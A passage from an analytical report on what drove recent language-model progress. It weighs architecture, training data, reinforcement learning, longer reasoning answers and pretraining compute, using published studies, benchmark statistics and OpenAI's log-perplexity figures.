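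R1-Zero and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model V3 had the same network, which is the clearest evidence that those gains didn't require a new architecture. OpenAI may have done something similar on a larger scale. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but if it's true, a better base model explains none of the progress between those models.

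### Linear attention in Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the strongest known model that doesn't use standard attention in most of its layers. Moonshot says only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better among the models it tested. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, K3 uses a form of linear attention in most layers and full attention in roughly every fourth.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. In its simplest form, the model updates a grid of numbers $S$ after each token and reads from it:

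$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_tq_t.$$

It stores the information $v_t$ under the label $k_t$, and later looks it up with a query $q_t$ that resembles the label. The computation per token stays the same however long the text is, but a grid of fixed size can't keep every detail of a million tokens. Moonshot's version can overwrite old information or let it fade. The remaining layers use full attention, so they can still look up an exact passage.

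K3 shows that a model close to the frontier can work without full attention in most of its layers, but not that linear attention made the model more capable. Moonshot reports that K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but attributes this to changes in architecture, training recipe and data together. The survey of mixture-of-experts models also describes Jamba, which alternates transformer layers with Mamba layers. Yann LeCun and others argue for more radical alternatives, but no developer has described a frontier model built on one.

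### How much computation new methods save

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs computation $C$ to reach some level of performance, and the new one reaches it with $C/5$, the gain is 5. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function $f(C)$, because it can be larger for big training runs than for small ones.

In 2024, Anson Ho and others inferred from hundreds of published models that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Hans Gundlach and others changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. They varied the activation function, positional encoding, normalisation between layers, learning-rate schedule and optimiser. Most of these changes reduced the computation needed by less than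 a factor of two.

The full comparison started from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and has a fixed-size memory. Together, the switch to a transformer and the later refinements gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including estimates from other studies for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers raised the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

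Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing gain appears only in larger training runs. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, and fitted a curve to the loss of each:

$$L_{\text{transformer}}=1.9+86.2\,C^{-0.093},\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}}=1.9+39.7\,C^{-0.067}.$$

Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as $C^{0.28}$, where $C$ is the LSTM's computation, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in $C$. A transformer without four of the later refinements followed almost the same curve as a modern one, so those refinements reduce the computation needed by a similar factor at every scale.

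The other change whose benefit depended on scale was in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more text. The 2022 study known as Chinchilla predicted the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}+1.69.$$

By this formula, a developer with ten times as much computation should use roughly three times as many parameters and three times as much text. An earlier rule, named after Jared Kaplan, recommended about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the two rules that switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels.

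The curves, when extended to those levels, gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounted for a factor of 352, the new division of computation for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms and found that the first two changes, which both depend on scale, made up 88% of the reconstructed gain.

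The total is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that an earlier version of the study extended the curves by about five orders of magnitude. In the study's own checks, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moved the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain.

Both changes came before GPT-4, and the study stops in 2023, so it provides little direct evidence about what improved models afterwards. It does show that a measured rate of progress can be misleading, because a high rate can come from using more computation on an old idea. If developers keep scaling up mixture-of-experts transformers, the models' advantage over an LSTM of equal performance grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

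### Estimates for the years after 2023

Estimates for recent progress are less certain and cover more kinds of improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study, which found efficiency gains of roughly two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and got higher estimates, though they were broadly consistent with earlier work.

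The Epoch AI article gives a rough guess that progress is now about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. The published pretraining estimates it collected range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. These estimates omit most improvements in post-training, and many developers don't disclose how much computation they use for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that some well-known estimates of three to four times a year agree only by accident, because some describe the cost of training a model and another describes the cost of running it.

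Comparisons within one company avoid some of these problems. Moonshot's 2.5-fold improvement from K2 to K3 took about a year. DeepSeek reports that the base model of V4.1-Flash has a third of the total parameters of V4-Pro's base model but comparable knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities. Its training probably took a little under half as much computation, judging by the parameters used per token multiplied by the number of training tokens. Both comparisons rely on the developers' own reports, and in both cases the network and the data changed at the same time.

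A tenfold gain every year would be hard to explain by architecture alone. Epoch AI notes that it would compound to a factor of a million over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two networks are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests that much of the difference came from better data.

### Better data as a separate cause

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested this for pretraining in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts are not comparable.

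At the largest training budget tested, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newest recipe gave 3.7. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended. The 2025 collection drew on a much larger part of the web, and its creators trained a classifier to select text that would improve a model.

The two gains don't simply multiply. Combining the newest recipe with the newest data gave a gain of 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44. The Gundlach study also found a total much smaller than the separate gains suggested. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is therefore a rough guide to relative importance and can't be used to divide the total gain between the two.

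The result may also differ for frontier models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful selection probably helps it more than it helps a large one. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to the network exist to make large training runs possible. A method that keeps a run on thousands of chips from failing would show little benefit in their experiments. They didn't test synthetic text or expert-written examples, both of which developers now use in large amounts.

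Synthetic text is text that a model writes for training, such as the answers used in distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case of distillation that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher, so it overstates the saving for a developer that has to train both models.

A model's architecture can increase the amount of training data it needs. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, says that a mixture-of-experts model needs more text as its total parameter count grows, including parameters it doesn't use for a given token, and that repeating text more than about twice hurts such a model even more than an ordinary one. A company that adopts this design to save computation may therefore need synthetic text sooner.

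DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash's post-training used no new algorithms and that all the substantive changes were in the data. The company built automatic systems to create tasks and environments for agents, then used more of them in reinforcement learning. It's hard to say whether the data or reinforcement learning deserves the credit, because the tasks were useful only as practice material.

Patel would count all of this as data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he describes reinforcement learning as a way to produce data, because a company uses computation to find good answers and then trains the model on them. He adds that companies pay experts to write examples for very specific jobs, such as checking the documents for a company merger. But if data includes everything a model produces during reinforcement learning, the claim that data drives progress becomes almost true by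 definition and no longer distinguishes better text from a better training method.

Beren Millidge argued something similar a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but saw signs that methods were starting to matter more. He cited the Muon optimizer, DeepSeek's changes to attention and the breakthroughs that made reinforcement learning work. He also mentioned mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers usually continue next-token training on more carefully chosen text. It is hard to classify as a change in method or data, because its benefit depends on the choice of text.

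A model could be fundamentally new by learning much more from the same amount of data, but Patel sees little sign of that. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, about 225,000 times as many. Larger models of the same kind would not close this gap. In the Chinchilla formula, the model-size term would disappear for an infinitely large model. With the best division of computation between model size and data, that term is about 0.82 times the data term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without changing the loss. This would reduce the data required by a factor of only about 8.5 ($1.82^{1/0.28}$).

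### What fast catch-up by open models shows

Patel also points to how quickly other companies catch up, citing an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A competitor can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but it can't see the developer's training tricks. If those tricks were responsible for most of the progress, he says, catching up should be harder.

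The weakness of this argument is that training on a model's answers can pass on abilities that came from any source, including reinforcement learning, as with the small models that DeepSeek distilled. If a competitor copies a leading model this way, that shows that data can transfer an ability, but not that better data created it.

Methods can also spread quickly. DeepSeek matched o1 within months, although OpenAI had not published its training method and hid o1's full chains of thought. DeepSeek may have benefited from the answers from OpenAI's models in its pretraining text, and also from knowing that long chains of thought worked. DeepSeek and Moonshot both use Muon, which suggests that open developers also learn from each other's reports.

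Open models have also caught up unevenly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model with 375 billion parameters that approaches the best closed models on agent tasks but remains well behind them on Humanity's Last Exam and on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Moonshot AI acknowledges in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 is noticeably worse to use than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

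The difference is especially large in a cyber evaluation described in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a long scenario, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results measure what those models can do rather than what ordinary users can get from them.

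The remaining gaps have several possible explanations. Expert data in science and security may be harder to buy or copy than data for everyday programming, which would be consistent with Patel's view. But DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as trailing "giant models" on scientific work, and attributes the weaker factual knowledge of another small model, V4-Flash, to its size. Some closed models may be larger, or may have had more reinforcement learning on these tasks, but their developers don't publish the figures needed to determine which explanations are correct.

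## What the statistics of released models show

Anyone can record a model's release date and scores, even if it is a closed frontier model. Researchers have used hundreds of these records to work out when progress sped up and to estimate how much different factors contributed. But companies choose what to release and when.

### When progress sped up

Epoch AI used four measures in its April 2026 study of whether progress had accelerated. The first two were its Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. It built the third from mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and mock AIME problems. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

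The mathematics tests differ in difficulty, so Epoch estimated an ability $\theta_i$ for each model from its answers to individual questions. It modelled the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ describes how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. With $a_j=1$, one more unit of ability raises that to 73%.

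Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure, with $t$ as the time in years.

| Curve | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | Constant progress |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new slope |
| Line with at most one break | The data determine the date | One change of pace |
| Line with a logarithmic term | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
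| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | Acceleration that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Infinite growth by a fixed date |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the scores over the following six months and measured the error. Then it added one more release and repeated the test. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same overall conclusions.

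Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Across the other three, the two separate lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the study can't establish a precise growth rate or rule out a smoother acceleration.

A later update from Epoch AI puts growth on the index at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, it scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous record holder. In the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record had risen by only 3.8 points.

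Epoch chose its list of curves after reasoning models had appeared, and testing on unseen data doesn't fully remove this advantage of hindsight. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change to April 2024 on the index and October 2024 for time horizons. April was five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so something else may have started the acceleration. The date could also be a few months off, because it depends on the slower early trend, which is estimated partly from scores from before 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which describes the same change as a rise from about 8 to 15 points a year, warns that those scores are highly uncertain.

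### Why the split can't identify a cause

Reasoning models combined more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written chains of thought, which is why Epoch's trends can't separate the effects of the three. In a simplified form, a statistical model of the jump would be

$$\text{score}=\text{trend}+b_R R+b_I I+b_C C,$$

where $R$, $I$ and $C$ are 1 for a model with heavy reinforcement learning, high inference compute and long chains of thought, and 0 otherwise. If all three switch from 0 to 1 in the same models, the data determine only the sum $b_R+b_I+b_C$. A jump of seven points could be five from reinforcement learning and two from inference compute, or the reverse. Adding a hundred more models with the same combination would not help. Researchers need models that have one of these features without the others.

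The ordinary models are also an imperfect baseline, because at least one of them benefited from reasoning training. Anson Ho and Arden Berg note in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that DeepSeek partly distilled its chat model V3 from an early version of R1. If other developers did the same, the trend for ordinary models overstates what they would have achieved without reasoning training.

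The slower trend gives only an uncertain estimate of how much of the progress would have happened without reasoning models. From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the top score on the index rose by about 36 points in a little over three years. At 6 points a year, ordinary models would have gained about 19, or roughly half. That figure is an extrapolation, because Epoch AI's series of record-setting ordinary models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Developers had by then moved much of their effort to reasoning models, and nobody knows how good ordinary models would be in 2026 if companies had continued to concentrate on them.

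DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a cleaner comparison because they were built on the same base model. V3 scored 133.1 on the index and R1 scored 139.7. Better pretraining can't explain this 6.6-point gap, which is the same size as o1-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But R1 had more reinforcement learning than V3 and also wrote longer answers, so even this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

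### Gains outside mathematics and programming

Testers who have to mark thousands of answers prefer questions that a computer can check, and so do developers who use reinforcement learning. The available tests therefore overrepresent the tasks that are easiest to train on.

Progress on WeirdML has been steady even though its programming tasks are automatically given a numerical score, which suggests that automatic checking isn't sufficient for acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on tasks like these, which allow few attempts and no tools. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily go undetected.

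Ho and Berg compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on the benchmarks for which they had scores from both. Reasoning models did no better on average on about 10% of these benchmarks, and scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. They showed little improvement on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI also reportedly found that o1-preview was barely better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing text. But o1 beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions. Reasoning therefore helped with some tasks outside mathematics, though it's hard to predict which ones.

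### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, in February 2025 and GPT-5, a reasoning model, in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less computation than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 nevertheless scored 12 points higher on the Capabilities Index.

This is close to a natural experiment because it separates two things that usually increase together. If training compute were the main cause of progress, GPT-5 should have been worse. According to the same article, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, o3, scored about 21 points higher than GPT-4.

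Epoch argues that OpenAI found a better use for its computation. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. Reasoning methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million. These figures are rough and exclude experiments. OpenAI's total spending on research computation probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

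OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that this would have taken too long. A larger model is slower and more expensive to run in training environments, and developers need many trial runs and a large supply of good tasks. OpenAI was under pressure from competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, and a smaller model would be cheaper to serve.

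Some observers took GPT-4.5's disappointing reception as a sign that larger pretraining runs had stopped paying off. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a different explanation, which is that companies had run out of chips. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so a run 100 times larger would need

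$$\frac{100\times25{,}000}{3}\approx 830{,}000$$

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run with $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations would probably have occupied about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to answer users' questions and run experiments.

The two explanations are compatible. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but was on hold until reasoning no longer offered such easy gains. The essay *AI in 2025* argues that large models were too hard to serve, and estimates that post-training is about 30 times more efficient than pretraining for the next unit of computation. A company could prefer post-training for either reason even if a larger pretraining run would still have produced a better model.

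GPT-4.5's score also shows that pretraining could still improve models. It was about 8 points above that of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and set a record for ordinary models. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the gain came from the larger training run and how much from better data or methods.

Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4, released in July 2025, on more data than any earlier model, and a chart in the launch video suggests that its reinforcement learning used about as much computation as its pretraining. Grok 4 still scored 3 points below GPT-5, which suggests that reinforcement learning compute is not a full explanation either. Better methods or data may explain GPT-5's lead.

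The GPT-4.5 comparison can't show which part of GPT-5's development made the difference, because GPT-5 had more post-training, used more computation on each answer and came out half a year later. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o's base model, the gain of about 20 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came entirely from changes made after pretraining. If OpenAI used a newer base model, better pretraining data may also have contributed.

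### The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning

The idea that reasoning can replace nine tenths of pretraining probably comes from Ho and Berg's estimate, so it isn't independent evidence for it. They first took models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve $f(C)$ that predicts a benchmark score from pretraining compute $C$. For a reasoning model with score $s$, built on an ordinary model trained with compute $C_0$, the compute-equivalent gain is

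$$\text{CEG}=\frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C_0}.$$

Here $f^{-1}(s)$ is the amount of pretraining that an ordinary model would need to reach the same score. Suppose an ordinary model scores 50%, and the curve predicts that ten times as much pretraining would raise its score to 70%. If reasoning training also raises the score to 70%, the gain is 10.

For o1 compared with GPT-4o, this gave a roughly ninefold gain on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, estimates ranged from factors of 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. They consider a tenfold gain plausibly larger than the gains from the transformer and from mixture of experts, at least on these tests.

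The range is wide partly because of the method. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a large increase in compute barely changes the score, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated gain. Ho and Berg also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. And $f^{-1}(s)$ can correspond to a training run that is impossible because not enough text exists for it.

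Ho and Berg used Anthropic's models to estimate how much of the gain came from training and how much from using more compute at inference. Users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended thinking, a long chain of thought before the answer. Ho and Berg assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. They attributed its improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet without extended thinking to training, and the further improvement with extended thinking to inference compute. The two contributions were roughly equal. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each.

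### Ord's division of the gain

Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the improvement that Ho and Berg credited to training may therefore have come from longer answers. Ord uses the same data in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and concludes that longer answers produced most of the gain.

His method compares the two models at the same answer length. The reasoning model's score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens $n$, so he could extend this line, $S(n)$, down to the length at which the older model answered. If the older model scores $s_0$ with $n_0$ tokens and the reasoning model uses up to $n_1$ tokens, the total gain is

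$$S(n_1)-s_0=\underbrace{S(n_0)-s_0}_{\text{boost at equal length}}+\underbrace{S(n_1)-S(n_0)}_{\text{boost from longer answers}}.$$

On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the boost at equal answer length was 6 percentage points, and answers about 30 times as long added another 28. Longer answers therefore accounted for 82% of the 34-point total. The share was 63% on GPQA Diamond (15 of 24 points) and 92% on a mock AIME test (45 of 49 points).

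Ord also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic made other improvements, they would account for some of the boost at equal length, and the share due to reinforcement learning alone would be even smaller. A straight line can't continue forever on a scale that stops at 100%, but Ord found that S-shaped curves led to the same conclusion.

A bigger problem is that the calculation attributes to longer answers a benefit that depended on training. Ord acknowledges that reinforcement learning taught the model to use longer chains productively. A complete comparison for the MATH problems would have four scores, measured in points above the older model's ordinary score, but one of them is missing.

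| Model | Same answer length | About 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | Unknown |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6 | +34 |

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, all 34 points depended on the training. If it could have gained 20 points, perhaps by voting among many answers, training would have added the other 14. Ord's 82% fairly describes how the finished model's score depends on answer length, but we can't infer from it how much of the improvement would have happened without reinforcement learning.

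### More training compared with longer answers

Ord then examined the effect of increasing reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. OpenAI later published a version of the charts with relative compute figures, which confirms the factor of 100.

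Inference compute therefore added about 30 points per tenfold increase, and reinforcement learning about 16.5. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take $60/16.5\approx3.6$ tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,300. Ord rounds the reinforcement learning slope to half the inference slope, or 15 points per tenfold increase, which gives a factor of 10,000. He found a similar result in a chart of o3's training, where accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

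If the slope is half as steep, ten times as much reinforcement learning should help about as much as using $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as many tokens. OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 fits this well, since o3 had roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning and needed about a third as many tokens to match o1. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests, though outsiders don't know how much more reinforcement learning it had.

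At first, the extra training added little to total compute. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining and o3's used 10%, total training compute rose by only about 9%. Getting the same benefit from longer answers would have roughly tripled the compute needed for every answer. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concludes that gains for so little extra compute will soon end and that further progress from this approach will depend mostly on longer answers.

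Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought, but considers the slopes relating performance to compute weak evidence. They are based on a few data points from the method's early days, when OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently. In one set of small experiments, performance improved more than twice as fast with added compute under a newer method as under GRPO. The article also notes that some tasks, including many of METR's, were impossible for earlier models with any amount of inference compute. On those tasks, longer answers could not have replaced the training.

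### Later models need fewer tokens

When a later model reaches the same score with fewer tokens, longer answers can't explain the improvement. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold each year.

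Part of this saving probably comes from distillation. A newer model trained on an earlier one's long solutions may solve similar problems with a much shorter answer. This would appear in Ord's calculation as a boost at equal length, even though the earlier model used a lot of inference compute to produce the training data.

Epoch also mentions rapid growth in how much a model can work out without writing intermediate steps. This growth doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning and may require larger models. If so, better pretraining would also partly explain why later models can write less.

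Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a similar shift across many models. He compared the ten best models at each token budget in successive half-years. Later models scored higher with the same number of tokens, but the gains from adding tokens leveled off in every period. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,000 needed by the models with more compute. The post, however, gives the exchange rate between training compute and tokens as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25 times.

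The models in that comparison also differ in data and methods, so the exchange rate isn't purely an effect of training compute. The post also looked for signs that companies were training models on earlier models' reasoning. It found that inference was becoming cheaper and models smaller, which would both make this easier, but public data can't show how much companies do it.

Token use can also rise because models take on bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge. Suppose a model spends $5 on a job a person would do for $100, and its successor spends $50 on a job a person would do for $1,000. The successor uses ten times as much inference compute, but both models cost 5% of the human price. If the successor instead spent $50 on the original job, it would be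 relying on extra inference in a way that will eventually become too expensive.

Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models doing bigger tasks at a similar fraction of what a human would cost. It illustrates this with invented data, so it doesn't establish that this happened. But the argument shows that a growing token count is poor evidence that longer answers caused the improvement, especially on measures such as METR's time horizon, where the tasks themselves get longer.

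### Base and post-trained models at equal pretraining compute

Open models allow another comparison, because their developers often publish the base model as well. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing model evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones to estimate what post-training can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve

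$$q(z)=y_0+\frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta z)}},$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute. They chose the parameters so that about 98% of post-trained models fall below the curve. They preferred this to the single best score because a few models are extreme outliers. One model based on Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best with the same base scored 8%. The first may have had the test questions in its training data.

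They then compared the official base models with the curve. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the base models were already close to the curve. On the hardest MATH problems and on IFEval, a test of instruction following, they were far below it at the same pretraining compute. Post-training also raised scores much less on the other three benchmarks, including GPQA, than on MATH and IFEval.

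This supports the view that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, while post-training matters more for mathematics and following instructions. But the comparison favours post-trained models, because each base model has one official version, while the curve describes the best results from many attempts to improve it. This can exaggerate the gap, but it doesn't readily explain why the gap is so much larger in mathematics than in knowledge.

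The small gain on GPQA is surprising, since R1-Zero scored 17 points higher than V3 on that test's hardest subset. Few models in the collection had as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, and the benchmark setup may have given models little room to write out their reasoning. Post-training here also ranges from light fine-tuning to long reinforcement learning, so the gap doesn't measure what any one method contributed.

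Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a curve fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. In mathematics, later models scored above the curve more often. This suggests that, for a fixed amount of pretraining, models improved faster in mathematics than in knowledge. But most periods were only three months long, so the test could easily miss slow improvement.

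A second analysis held the number of parameters fixed. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated upper limit on scores for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Larger models therefore kept their advantage in knowledge. Developers trained later small models on much more text, so post-training can't explain the whole improvement. Leaked test questions could also have raised the scores. The researchers found no clear evidence of this in AIME 2025 results from 90 frontier models, but they couldn't exclude a modest effect.

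### Questions that more scores can't answer

Collecting more scores from released models will not show how well pretraining would have worked if companies had invested more in it during 2025, because the models needed to test this don't exist. A small contribution from pretraining in that period could reflect exhausted returns or a temporary shortage of chips.

Even the amount of compute behind a released model depends partly on what is counted. Epoch asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. Leaving it out overstates how much compute the smaller model saves, as with DistilBERT, but including all of it counts the larger model's training entirely toward one product, even though the larger model may have helped to train several others.

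Settling the disagreement between Ord and his critics would take a controlled test. A developer would save copies of one model after different amounts of reinforcement learning, starting with none, and test each copy at several answer lengths. This would supply the score missing from the comparison of the two Claude models and show how the benefits of training and longer answers depend on each other. OpenAI's charts for o1 come close, but one varies the training and the other varies the inference compute, so they don't show what happens when both change.

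## What developers' internal measurements show

Unlike outsiders, developers can test their base models directly. In November 2026, parts of two sets of internal measurements became public. OpenAI published measurements of how well its base models since GPT-3.5 predict text, and METR reported how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI systems were speeding up the research used to develop those models.

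### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published log-perplexity figures for the company's base models, mainly to argue that developers should agree on limits based on such a measure. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

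| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | close to GPT-4's | about 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | roughly 0.82 | 2.27 |
| Model behind OpenAI's recent mathematics results (2026) | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

OpenAI states the first two values and the last one in its text, and shows the whole series in a chart. The entry for GPT-5.2 is based on Zvi Mowshowitz, who saw little difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 in the chart. The value for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from an approximate comparison by Microsoft. OpenAI doesn't name the model at 0.76 in its text, but it is probably the base of GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model.

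The fall in 2026 was therefore about 0.15, nearly twice the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Why a fall of 0.15 can matter

If $L$ is the log-perplexity, the perplexity is $e^L$. GPT-4's base model had a perplexity of 2.48, meaning that its average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. The newer model's perplexity is 2.14. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%.

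Over a passage of 100 tokens, a fall of 0.15 per token lowers the total surprise by 15, so the newer model gives the passage a probability $e^{15}$ (about three million) times as high. The newer model isn't three million times as likely to write a working program, because a program can work without matching OpenAI's code word for word.

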